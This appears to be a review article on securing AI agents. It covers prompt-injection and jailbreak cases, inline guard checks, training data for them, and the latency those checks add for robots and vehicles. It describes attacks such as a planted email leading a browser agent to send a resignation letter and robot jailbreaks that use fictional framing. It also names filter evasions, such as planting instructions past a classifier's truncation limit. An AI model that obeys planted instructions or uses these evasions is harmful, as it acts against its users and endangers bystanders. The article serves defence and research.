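# Securing AI agents in real time: the latency of runtime checks and the scarcity of adversarial training data

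## How agents are attacked, checked and trained to resist

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, or a related model that also takes in images, pursues a task by calling software tools or moving a body such as a robot. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts, often with nobody approving the individual steps. Because it acts on what it reads and hears, anyone who can supply some of that text or speech can try to steer it. Developers protect agents mainly by adding checks that inspect their inputs and actions while they run, and by training the agents or the checks on examples of attacks. Checks add delay that a robot, a car or a voice assistant may not be able to tolerate, and good examples of attacks are scarce.

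### The agent loop

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into eight stages: perceiving the request, retrieving stored information, reasoning, planning, selecting an action, executing it, observing the result, and reflecting. Simple agents skip several of these, and for most purposes the work can be simplified to observing, deciding and acting.

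An office agent may be able to search an employee's inbox, read messages and send email. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a set of attack tests run on a live agent, formally defines the loop such a system runs. At step *t*, the software around the model assembles a context C_t from the developer's standing rules, the user's request, the agent's own messages and actions so far, and outside content such as emails, web pages and tool outputs. The software turns this context into a single text sequence, x_t = Γ(C_t). From that sequence, the model Π proposes an action, u_t = Π(x_t), which is either a reply to the user or a tool call. A gate then checks the context and the proposed call and returns allow, review or block. If the call is allowed, the tool runs, its output joins the context, and the next step begins. An unprotected agent is the same system with a gate that allows every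 call.

A robot that moves around an office building and follows spoken instructions is an example of an *embodied* agent. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its operation as a loop. The robot combines the instruction, its memory and its sensor readings into a structured picture of its surroundings, then reasons internally, makes a plan and produces an executable action. The action changes the physical world, and the sensors pick up the change on the next pass. Some newer robots run on a single vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words directly into movements and may never write down a plan that anyone could inspect.

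For either agent, the full record of observations and actions on one task is a *trajectory*.

### A prompt injection and a jailbreak

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example found by an automated attacker that the company had trained against its own browser agent. The attacker placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that criminals have also hidden instructions for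 AI assistants in real phishing emails.

The weakness arises when the software turns the context into one text. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*), so they receive the employee's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of input. The labels the software attaches can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tested five models inside OpenClaw, an agent program with access to email, chat and files. Attacks by email, which the software labelled as tool output, had an *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that achieve what the attacker wanted) of 2% to 20%, depending on the model. Attacks posted in a group chat succeeded every time on all five models. The researchers inspected the software and found that it gave group messages the same label as the user's own words.

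A *jailbreak* is an instruction worded so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. The attacker gives the instruction to the model directly. Suppose someone tells the mobile robot to move a heavy cart out of the lobby and leave it across a fire exit, and the robot refuses. The person then repeats the request, adding that the building is only a simulation and nobody can be harmed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests fictional settings like this one, along with other techniques, such as rewriting the harmful request in innocent words or telling the model to output the movements even if it voices a refusal. Some attacks are automated, with a second language model repeatedly rewording the request until the robot's planner complies.

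In that study, an average of 47.7% of malicious instructions led to completed harm in a household simulator when no check was in place. Completed harm is the right measure because, as Liu and colleagues note, a robot jailbreak succeeds only if the model accepts the intent, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot is physically able to carry it out. A test that only records whether the model refused will overstate the danger.

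### Where a check can sit

An *inline check* is a security test that must return a result before the agent's next step can take effect. Wang and colleagues sort these checks by position into perception, planning and control. The office agent has equivalents of all three positions.

An input check screens what the agent reads before it reaches the model. In Zhao and colleagues' defence, this layer searches incoming text for fixed patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or claims of higher authority. The resignation email would get past it if its author avoided the usual phrases.

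A plan check runs after the agent has decided what to do and before it acts. This timing suits the robot's cart problem, where one instruction mixes an acceptable errand with a dangerous one. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* that a single yes or no on such an instruction either misses the hazard or rejects the legitimate work. Their system splits the instruction into parts, judges each part in the context of the whole, and plans only for the parts it judges safe. On 97 long mixed instructions, no attack succeeded, and the robot completed the safe part in 83.5% of cases. However, the system makes many language model calls before the robot starts to move.

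A check on each action runs immediately before the agent calls a tool or moves, so it can compare the specific action with the user's request. If the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent is about to email a resignation to the chief executive, the mismatch is plain however cleverly the planted text was written. Wang and colleagues describe a general tradeoff in which early checks can stop an attack sooner, while late ones have more information about what the agent is about to do but must keep pace with it.

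A developer can put checks at several positions. Zhao and colleagues combined their text filter with a gate on tool calls and, with one of the five models, stopped every attack in their own test set. They had written seven of the gate's rules for the resources in that test environment, so the result is weak evidence of how well the combination would stop unforeseen attacks.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and people

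The check that needs the least computation is a fixed rule. It compares a proposed action with a written condition, such as no transfers to unknown accounts or no movement into a marked zone. Rules are precise and easy to audit, and they catch the problems their authors anticipated.

A small classifier is a model trained to sort inputs or actions into safe and unsafe. It can detect risks that no written rule covers, if they resemble its training examples. Llama Guard, a widely used model that screens text for harmful content, is one example. Security researchers use the term *guard model* for any separate learned model that judges an agent's inputs or actions.

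Larger guard models act as judges, reasoning about whether the request, the history and the proposed action are consistent with one another. Among the systems listed in *guardscope* (2026), ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and tests sequences of actions against them, and GuardAgent turns a safety request into code that does the testing. Some designs have several models debate before giving a verdict. Judges handle unfamiliar situations better than other checks, but they are slow. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may also fail when the planner does if both are built on the same model or receive the same corrupted information about their environment.

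The last kind of check is human review. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a procedure in which the agent's run stops before a sensitive tool call, the software saves its state, and the run resumes when someone approves or rejects the call. This works for cancelling an order but not for a robot's individual movements.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check can block something harmless or let through something dangerous. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Suppose the office agent's gate has judged 10,020 tool calls (the counts are invented):

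| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The false positive rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%, and the miss rate is 2 / 20, or 10%. But only 18 of the 118 calls that the gate blocked were dangerous, because harmless calls are so much more common. A real gate, Zhao and colleagues' defence, had about the same false positive rate on ordinary office work, where it interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls, sending eight to a person and blocking one.

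Small error rates add up when a check runs at every step. If a check wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a task of *n* harmless actions is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 50 actions, that chance is about 39%.

A check's miss rate means little without its false positive rate, because lowering one usually raises the other. RoboSafe, the strictest check that Wang and colleagues tested, uses a language model to reason about every movement of the robot. It missed only 7% of attacks but blocked 91% of safe instructions. AgentSpec, which relies on fixed rules, blocked 3% of safe instructions but missed 80% of attacks.

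### What an agent learns from

To train an agent or a guard model to resist attacks, developers need *adversarial examples*. The term has an older meaning in image recognition; here it means an attack on an agent recorded with its task, its environment and the correct behaviour, so that a model can learn from it. For the two running cases an example would contain roughly this:

| Part | Office agent | Mobile robot |
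|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft an out-of-office reply | Clear a cart out of the lobby |
| Tools or scene | Inbox with ordinary mail; tools to search, read and send | Floor plan, cart, exits, available movements |
| Planted content | Email directing the agent to resign | False claim of a simulation, with an order to block the exit |
| Trajectory | Every message read and tool call made | Speech, images, plan and movements |
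| Label | Unsafe at the call that sends the letter | Unsafe at the movement that blocks the exit |
| Correct behaviour | Ignore the email and write the reply | Move the cart and keep the exit clear |

Attack sentences labelled "malicious" are relatively easy to collect, but a model trained on the text alone learns what attacks look like and very little about which ones work or at what point the agent should have behaved differently. An attack's success depends on more than its text. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 460,000 attack emails that participants in a public challenge had submitted against an email assistant. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past its defences, trigger a tool call, and supply both the right destination and the right content. Defences caught about half of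 the submissions, another 47% got past them but triggered no tool call, and only 0.72% met every condition.

A trajectory can also contain an attack and still be safe, because the agent noticed the attack and carried on with its job. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels "contains a risk" and "is unsafe" separately, and marks the step at which things first go wrong. *MobileGrail* (2026), a project on guard models for phone agents, applies a stricter test. It counts a trajectory as unsafe only if some action had an effect that the user had not authorised, and it labels the step that produced the effect. Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary program code to inspect the inbox or the bank account afterwards and check whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. They avoid using a language model for this because the planted text might fool it too.

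Harmless examples matter nearly as much as attacks in training data. For each unsafe trajectory, Zheng and colleagues generate two others that share its history up to the critical step, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it finds a safe way to continue. They also add a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that a guard model does not learn to treat sending email, for example, as suspicious in itself. Hashmi and colleagues found that their detector raised a false alarm on 65.2% of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. Training it on such texts cut the figure to 0.6% but slightly worsened detection on a separate set of attacks.

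### The two constraints

The main constraint on inline checks is time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guard model project, says long tasks can involve dozens or even hundreds of sequential tool calls, so a half-second check on each call would add 50 seconds to a 100-call task. The project instead checks once, just before the final reply goes out, and judges that reply together with the tool calls and observations that led to it. This is faster, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending a harmful email during the task. A robot that sends 50 commands a second to its motors has 20 milliseconds between commands, whereas the checks in Wang and colleagues' study took from almost no time to 23 seconds per task. Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently required more time and computation across the defences they surveyed.

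A shortage of data limits training. Unsafe runs are rare in real use, and Zheng and colleagues add that making examples by hand is expensive and hard to extend across many tools, situations and risks. As the table above shows, making an example means building a working inbox or a simulated building, finding an attack that succeeds in it, identifying the step that did the damage and producing a harmless counterpart.

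Training happens once, before the agent goes into use, whereas an inline check adds overhead at every step thereafter. For this reason, Liu and colleagues see low runtime overhead as the main advantage of hardening the model itself, though they would not rely on hardening alone, since attackers can try things the training never covered. Choosing checks over training does not remove the need for data, because apart from fixed rules, the checks fast enough for a tight deadline are mostly small classifiers, which also have to learn from examples of attacks.

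## Where the time in a check goes

The *latency* of a check is the time from sending something to be checked until the verdict arrives. For a guard that is itself a language model, this formula is a good approximation:

latency = transfer + queue + (context tokens / reading speed) + (output tokens / writing speed)

Suppose the office agent is about to send an email, and a guard model on another server has to approve it (the numbers are invented). The request and the verdict together spend 20 milliseconds on the network, and the request waits 10 milliseconds for a free processor. The guard reads 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of task history at 20,000 tokens a second, which takes 200 milliseconds. It then writes a 100-token verdict at 100 tokens a second, which takes one second. The total is 1.23 seconds, and writing takes about four-fifths of it. If the guard wrote only one token,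 the check would take 0.24 seconds.

### Transfer and queueing

Published timings often leave out the time it takes to send data to and from the guard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard model in commercial use, sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten. Its measurements cover only the model call on a single chip, without network or application overhead. Calling a guard over the internet adds a round trip to every check, and running a small guard on the agent's own machine avoids most of that delay.

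Queueing depends on how many requests share the hardware and how the server groups them. Servers often process requests in batches, which lets a chip do more work in the same time but can delay each request. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports timings for AgentRedGuard, a classifier with 142 million parameters (a measure of a model's size) that looks for planted instructions in tool responses. On one core of an Apple processor, checking a single response took a median of 39 milliseconds. In batches of 32, the average fell to about 20 milliseconds per response, but at that rate a whole batch takes about 640 milliseconds, and an agent would have to wait for all of it. Batching is therefore better suited to scanning stored messages overnight than to checking responses while an agent waits to act.

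### Why written reasoning is slow

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* by Narendra (2026) divides a language model's work into two phases. In the first, prefill, the model reads the input and turns it into internal vectors. Prefill is fast because the model can process many input tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Decode therefore often takes most of a guard's time, even when the internal vectors already hold the information needed for a verdict.

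A small classifier skips decode and converts its internal vectors directly into a score. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* is a larger language model, but it generates only one token, meaning allow or block, so it spends nearly all of its time reading the input.

A judge model that explains its decisions takes longer with every word it writes. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) timed two guard models on an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor over 277 steps from 50 tasks. Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, took 0.15 seconds a step and wrote three tokens on average. Safety Sentry has half as many parameters but took 1.57 seconds, because it wrote 78 tokens. If both models spent about the same time reading, each additional token took roughly 19 milliseconds.

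The longer answer is useful because it explains the decision. Safety Sentry decides whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse, and it gives a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. A person who received only the word "unsafe" from Llama Guard would have to go back through the record to find out why. Safety Sentry writes a short block of reasoning, then its decision, then the stated reason, so a developer could let a harmless action proceed before the answer is finished.

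StepGuard, the guard model that Zheng and colleagues trained, has no such shortcut. It is instructed to write four to seven sentences on the evidence behind an action, its purpose and its consequences before giving a verdict. On average, it writes 195.5 tokens and takes 599.9 milliseconds per call. TS-Guard, another guard model in the same test, wrote only 13% more tokens but took 53% longer, probably because it has 7 billion parameters to StepGuard's 4 billion, and larger models usually write each token more slowly.

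When a guard rejects a plan, revising and rechecking it can take far longer than the verdict itself. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tests TRIAD, a system in which the guard returns its objections to the agent, the agent revises its plan, and the guard checks it again. A plan that passes after *r* revisions requires *r* + 1 verdicts and *r* rewritten plans. TRIAD raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the largest overhead on a single step was 24.17 seconds. The worst cases usually combined a long context with the maximum number of attempts.

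The same thing happens when a guard repairs an agent's memory. Some agents store lessons from past tasks, and an attacker may be able to corrupt one of them. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores each stored lesson when the agent retrieves it. If the risk is too high, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard scores it again. ExpGuard added an average of 9.69 seconds per task. PIGuard, a text classifier, added only 0.69 seconds but stopped fewer attacks in every test. A language model that audited and rewrote lessons without ExpGuard's scoring step added 24.34 seconds.

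### Why later checks cost more

To judge an action in context, a guard needs the history of the task, which gets longer at every step. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, the guard reads *c* + *kd* tokens at the *k*th check. Over *n* checks, a guard that starts from the beginning each time reads

nc + d × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 500 more per step, a 20-step task requires 145,000 tokens of reading. A 40-step task requires 490,000, which is more than three times as much for a task only twice as long.

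*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures DART, a monitor that looks for signs of danger in the agent's internal vectors. DART's checks take longer as the conversation grows, so the paper reports the median time over all monitored steps instead of the time at one chosen length. It treats that figure as an upper bound because the test version reads the entire context afresh, although the agent's model has just read the same text and stored its intermediate results in a KV cache. A version built into the agent could reuse those results and would need only one quick vector calculation per check.

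A separate guard model cannot use the agent's cache, because a different model produces different intermediate results, but it can keep its own. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* reuses the saved state for the fixed part of its prompt and processes only the new request or response.

Limiting the input also keeps reading time down, but it creates a security problem. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that a classifier with 184 million parameters takes 11.6 milliseconds on inputs of up to 256 tokens. The classifier cuts off the end of longer texts, even a prompt of 1,001 characters, so an attacker who knows the limit can plant instructions after it. *Persona Guardrail* instead rejects anything over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the graphics processor. No text gets through unread, but the rule blocks 2.1% of production traffic, whether harmful or not.

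Some checks avoid slowing down as an agent's history grows by not reading all of it. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to translate an agent's written rules into logical conditions, which a solver then tests. The language model needs only the names of the tools, arguments and file types that have appeared so far. This list stops growing at about 10 kilobytes, so the check takes about as long late in a task as early on.

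### Measured costs

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) timed a fixed rule that searches an agent's prompts for sensitive data such as passwords and bank details. The rule took about a quarter of a millisecond on average over 10,000 calls. The table compares it with the learned checks.

| Check | Time | Tokens written | Hardware or conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
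| Rule that searches for sensitive data | 0.24 ms a call | None | Stand-in for the language model | Sidik and colleagues |
| MiniLM classifier, 23 million parameters | 9.5 ms a response (median) | None | One core of an Apple M-series processor | Dingeto and Leeney |
| Semalith classifier, 184 million | 11.6 ms a text | None | NVIDIA RTX 4090, up to 256 tokens | *Semalith v1.4* |
| AgentRedGuard classifier, 142 million | 39 ms a response (median) | None | One core of an Apple M-series processor | Dingeto and Leeney |
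| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.15 s a step | 3 | NVIDIA A40 | Chen, Hu and Wang |
| StepGuard, 4 billion | 599.9 ms a call | 195.5 | AgentDojo test tasks, every tool call checked | Zheng and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry, 4 billion | 1.57 s a step | 78 | NVIDIA A40 | Chen, Hu and Wang |
| ExpGuard | 9.69 s a task | Not given separately | Includes rewriting risky memories; consumes 1,598 tokens a task | Chen, Pan and colleagues |

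These set-ups differ too much for a precise ranking. Dingeto and Leeney give 25 to 50 milliseconds per text for Llama Guard and a similar guard on an NVIDIA A10G, a third or less of the time in the table. Their texts may have been shorter, since the guards read single tool responses without the rest of the task. StepGuard and Safety Sentry are about the same size, but StepGuard produced 326 tokens per second of checking time and Safety Sentry only 50. A gap that large probably comes more from hardware, software and input length than from the design of the guards. In *Persona Guardrail*, replacing general-purpose serving software with a purpose-built system cut the latency of a call by about 30%.

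Wang and colleagues timed several kinds of checks for a household robot in a single study. Fixed rules took almost no time, checks that made one call to a fine-tuned model took less than a second per task, and designs built around larger language models took 7 to 23 seconds. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

### Adding up over a task

StepGuard checked every tool call that agents made on the AgentDojo tasks, an average of 4.22 checks per task. At 599.9 milliseconds each, the checks took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time, which was therefore about 35 seconds.

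ShieldAgent, a slower guard in the same test, added 5.25 seconds to each task, or 12.04% of the total time. Each check took 896.3 milliseconds, and the agent also made more calls, 5.86 per task. With only 4.22 calls, ShieldAgent would have added 3.78 seconds, so more than half of its extra time compared with StepGuard came from the additional calls. These may have been retries, since the agent received feedback after each blocked call and could propose another, which then needed its own check.

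Percentages like these depend heavily on the speed of the agent. The agent in the Safety Sentry test took 3.75 seconds per step, and a 1.57-second check lengthened each step by 42%. The tasks averaged about 5.5 steps, so checking added nearly 9 seconds to about 21 seconds of work.

### The slowest checks

Averages hide the occasional slow check. *Tail latency* is the latency of the slowest few requests, and engineers often report it as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 requests out of 100 finish. An agent that makes many checks is quite likely to meet a slow one. If each check has a 1% chance of exceeding its 99th percentile, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* checks does so is

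1 − 0.99^n

If each check independently has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 18% for 20 checks and 63% for 100. If a guard only just meets a target for nine calls in ten, as in *Persona Guardrail*, the chance that at least one of 20 calls misses it is 88%. For a 99% chance that all 20 checks finish within a limit, each check must meet it about 99.95% of the time.

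Checks are not fully independent, because a busy server slows several requests in a row and a long context slows every check that follows. When slow checks cluster this way, fewer tasks include a slow check than the formula predicts, but the affected tasks have several.

Some kinds of check vary in duration more than others. The rule that Sidik and colleagues timed had a 99th percentile of at most 0.40 milliseconds, less than twice its mean. AgentRedGuard's 95th percentile was 72 milliseconds, a little under twice its median. Checks that can trigger repairs are much less predictable. TRIAD's worst overhead was almost five times its average. ExpGuard averaged 9.69 seconds with a standard deviation of 8.44 seconds, a spread that Chen, Pan and colleagues suggest may come from repeated repairs.

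### When the delay is tolerable

Many developers of these checks consider the overhead acceptable, and for office work they have a good case. *VIGIL* adds about 4 seconds, but the coding agents it is meant for run commands that take 4 to 6 seconds each, in tasks that last several minutes. Chen, Hu and Wang judge that 1.57 seconds a step is well within the time budget of an interactive agent. An employee who asks an agent for an out-of-office reply would probably accept a few more seconds' wait if the check stops the agent from sending a resignation letter instead.

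Users do not notice the delay from Dingeto and Leeney's classifier because it lasts only 39 milliseconds. Dingeto and Leeney attribute this to the check's position between a tool's response and the agent's next step, but the agent still has to wait for the verdict, and the user has to wait for the agent. A 5-second check in the same place would be obvious. Their point about the cost of running many agents is stronger, since one processor core can scan only about 50 responses a second with this classifier, even in batches. Beyond that rate, a company must buy more hardware or let the queue grow.

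A check's delay is harder to justify when the agent itself is faster. TRIAD's average overhead of 5.10 seconds was more than twice the time the unprotected agent needed for a step, though its developers considered the delay acceptable. If the agent in the Safety Sentry test took half a second per step instead of 3.75, the same check would make each step about four times as long. The delay budget is also harder to meet in long tasks, where contexts grow, and in designs that run several checks in a row, where delays add up.

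The argument fails when an action has a fixed deadline. A command to a motor, unlike an email, may be useless if it arrives late. A low average delay does not help if the one slow check happens as a person steps in front of the robot. At 50 commands a second, a robot would send 78 commands to its motors in the time Safety Sentry takes to judge one action.

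## Deadlines of robots, vehicles and voice agents

A delay before a task starts only postpones the task. If the office robot takes two seconds to check an instruction to clear a cart out of the lobby, it does the same job two seconds later. A delay does more harm inside a feedback loop, when the robot is already moving. By the time a movement passes the check, the robot is acting on an outdated view of its surroundings, and a person it saw two metres away may now be only one metre away.

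Many robot tests do not show this difference. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLALagBench* that only the robot moves in the standard test scenes, so a slow model finishes later but does not fail more often.

### Control periods and action chunks

The *control period* is the time between successive motor commands. It is 20 milliseconds at 50 commands a second and 50 milliseconds at 20 commands a second. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) treats the control period as a recurring deadline of about 33 milliseconds for robots that handle objects.

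Most current robot models miss that deadline even without a runtime check. Jung and colleagues timed four vision-language-action models, which took 117 to 396 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that fits inside a robot. A robot that waited for the model before every command could send at most 8.5 commands a second on the graphics card and 3.3 on the small computer. Larger models are slower still. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), increasing a model's size from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters cut the rate from 9.7 to 4.1 a second.

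Robots cope with slow models by planning several movements at once, in an *action chunk*. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used a model called π0.5, which outputs 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. In synchronous execution, the robot performs part of a chunk, then holds its position while the model computes the next one. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still performing the current one.

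Chunks give a check more time, because it can judge many movements together. The drawback is that the later movements in a chunk rest on an old image. Wen and colleagues measure this as *staleness*, the average time between capturing an image and performing a movement based on it. If the robot performs *H* movements from each chunk and the model's delay lasts *L* control periods, the staleness in control periods is

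(H − 1) / 2 + L

This holds for synchronous execution and the simplest form of asynchronous execution. With five movements per chunk and 20 commands a second, staleness is two periods, or 100 milliseconds, even if the model is instantaneous. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the staleness to 200 milliseconds. A check that holds back the whole chunk adds its own latency to *L*.

Chunks also set a hard limit on delay. Black and colleagues developed a method called real-time chunking, which fixes the movements the robot will make during the computation and fits the rest of the new chunk to them. The method works only if the delay is no longer than half a chunk, which for π0.5 is 25 periods, or half a second. The model and the local network already use about six periods, which leaves 380 milliseconds for a check. On the timings in the previous section, Llama Guard 3 would fit at 0.15 seconds,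 but StepGuard at 0.6 and Safety Sentry at 1.57 would not. (These guards read text and could not judge raw movements, so the comparison is only about time.)

A short check may add no delay, because the controller can switch chunks only at the start of a control period. *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that ran at 30 commands a second. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, its model took 35.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. This just missed the first switching point, at 33.3 milliseconds, so the new chunk had to wait until the second, at 66.7. A 10-millisecond check would fit into the remaining 31 milliseconds, but a 39-millisecond check would delay the new chunk by another control period.

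### How much delay hurts performance

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of delay by adding 0 to 250 milliseconds to robot models in a simulator, with 200 runs per setting. In one task, a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second. The model π0.5 succeeded 71.5% of the time with no delay and 40.5% of the time with 100 milliseconds of delay in synchronous execution. Picking up a moving bowl was easier, and success fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 milliseconds of delay changed success by only a few percentage points.

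The researchers trace the losses to stale information and to the pauses in synchronous execution. The robot had to place the bowl within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moved 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. When the arm was trying to drop an object into a moving basket, the pauses cut its average approach speed by 34%. Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, and at 200 milliseconds of delay it raised success on the basket task from 48.5% to 81.5%. It did not reliably help with the plate or the moving bowl, where the robot's information was still out of date.

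A robot that keeps moving while its model computes can also fail when nothing else in the scene moves, because its own position has changed. Zhu and colleagues tested this asynchronous execution in static scenes. As the delay grew from one control period to four, the average success rate fell from 94.2% to 60.0% for π0.5 and from 93.4% to 51.2% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

In their experiment on a real two-armed robot, using more recent information improved the results. For each step of jobs such as loading a dishwasher, the model proposed four chunks and then chose among them. The robot completed 64.7% of the jobs when the model chose using the image from the start of the computation, and 82.0% when it used a newer image, captured shortly before the switch.

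Designers can compensate for some delays. *FluentAct* (2026) reports success rates of 98.8% to 99.1% with delays of three to five control periods. Black and colleagues added delays of up to 200 milliseconds to real-time chunking and found no loss of performance on six real tasks, including folding shirts and making a bed. In *DASH*, asynchronous execution alone did not improve success, but training the model on images as old as those it would receive in use raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points over the same set-up without that training.

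These results make a steady, modest delay look manageable, but they are less reassuring when people are nearby or when the length of a check varies. A model can learn to predict where its own arm will be in a fifth of a second much more easily than whether someone will step forward. A check that usually takes 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes 400 is harder to plan around than one that always takes 100.

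### Why delay causes oscillation

Delay can also make a robot unstable. A robot that is balancing or following a moving object constantly corrects small errors. Suppose the error swings back and forth *f* times a second and each correction arrives *τ* seconds late. The correction is then out of step with the error by

phase lag = 360° × f × τ

When a correction lags 180° behind a swinging error, it pushes with the swing instead of against it, and if the correction is strong enough, the swings grow. For an error that completes one cycle per second, a 0.15-second check adds 54° of lag and a 0.5-second check adds 180°.

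The real limit is lower, because motors and sensors already add some lag. Engineers call the remaining allowance the *phase margin*. A controller that corrects swings of up to two per second and has a phase margin of 60° can tolerate an extra delay of at most 60 / (360 × 2), or 0.083 seconds. Llama Guard's 0.15 seconds would be too long. Gentler corrections that respond only to slower swings would allow more delay, but the robot would react more slowly to everything.

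On a real robot, Black and colleagues tested a method that smooths movement by averaging overlapping chunks. With an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, it made the arms oscillate so violently that the robot's protective stop cut in. Delay was not the only cause, since the team also ran real-time chunking and synchronous execution with the same delay.

A check adds phase lag only if every correction has to wait for it. Designers can avoid the lag by keeping slow checks out of the fast loop, as the next section explains.

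### Stopping near people

A robot keeps moving while it waits for a check's verdict. At 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk, it travels 0.23 metres during a 0.15-second check, 0.9 metres during a 0.6-second check and 2.4 metres during a 1.57-second check. It begins to brake only after the check ends.

Safety standards for factory robots include this distance in the space that they require between a robot and a person. The method comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, confirm that the 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-2, has absorbed the specification and made its methods mandatory. In the form that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses, the protective separation distance is

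S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here *v_h* is the person's approach speed and *v_r* the robot's speed towards the person. *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, *T_s* the time the robot takes to stop, and *B* the distance it covers while braking. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before being detected, and *Z* for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the usual calculation assumes the robot keeps its full speed throughout the reaction time and then slows at a constant rate. Each extra second of reaction time therefore adds *v_h* + *v_r* metres to the distance.

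*Distributed Virtual Model Control* gives example values for a small robot arm. The person approaches at 0.8 metres a second and the arm at 0.3. The system reacts in 0.08 seconds, and the arm stops in 0.15. With allowances of 0.08 metres for reaching and 0.04 for measurement errors, the separation distance is about 0.35 metres if the arm brakes evenly. Adding a 0.15-second check to the reaction time raises the distance to 0.52 metres, and a 1.57-second check raises it to 2.08.

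The faster the movement, the more distance a delay adds. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, from another standard, ISO 13855, and adds the robot's speed if the robot may also approach. In an example in Yang, Liu and colleagues' *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time adds 0.156 metres. The table applies the three timings to a mobile robot and a car.

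| Check | Time | Robot travels at 1.5 m/s | Added separation if a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | Car travels at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | 0.23 m | 0.47 m | 1.5 m |
| StepGuard | 0.60 s | 0.90 m | 1.86 m | 6.0 m |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | 2.4 m | 4.87 m | 15.7 m |

The added separation applies only if the check is part of the chain that triggers a stop. In the factory cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows down when someone enters the outer zone and stops when someone enters the inner one. A guard model that reviews the robot's instructions separately does not lengthen the robot's reaction time, however slow the model is. It would do so only if the robot relied on it to detect the person or approve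 the stop.

A robot with a scanner still needs the guard, because the scanner detects people but not what the robot is trying to do. For example, it would not stop the robot from blocking a fire exit with a cart. The guard may be the only protection against a danger like that, and the robot keeps moving towards the exit until the guard finishes its check.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and the phase of its stride, so the distance calculation has to use the longest time measured. If a guard does have to trigger the stop, a designer would also have to include the guard's longest measured latency.

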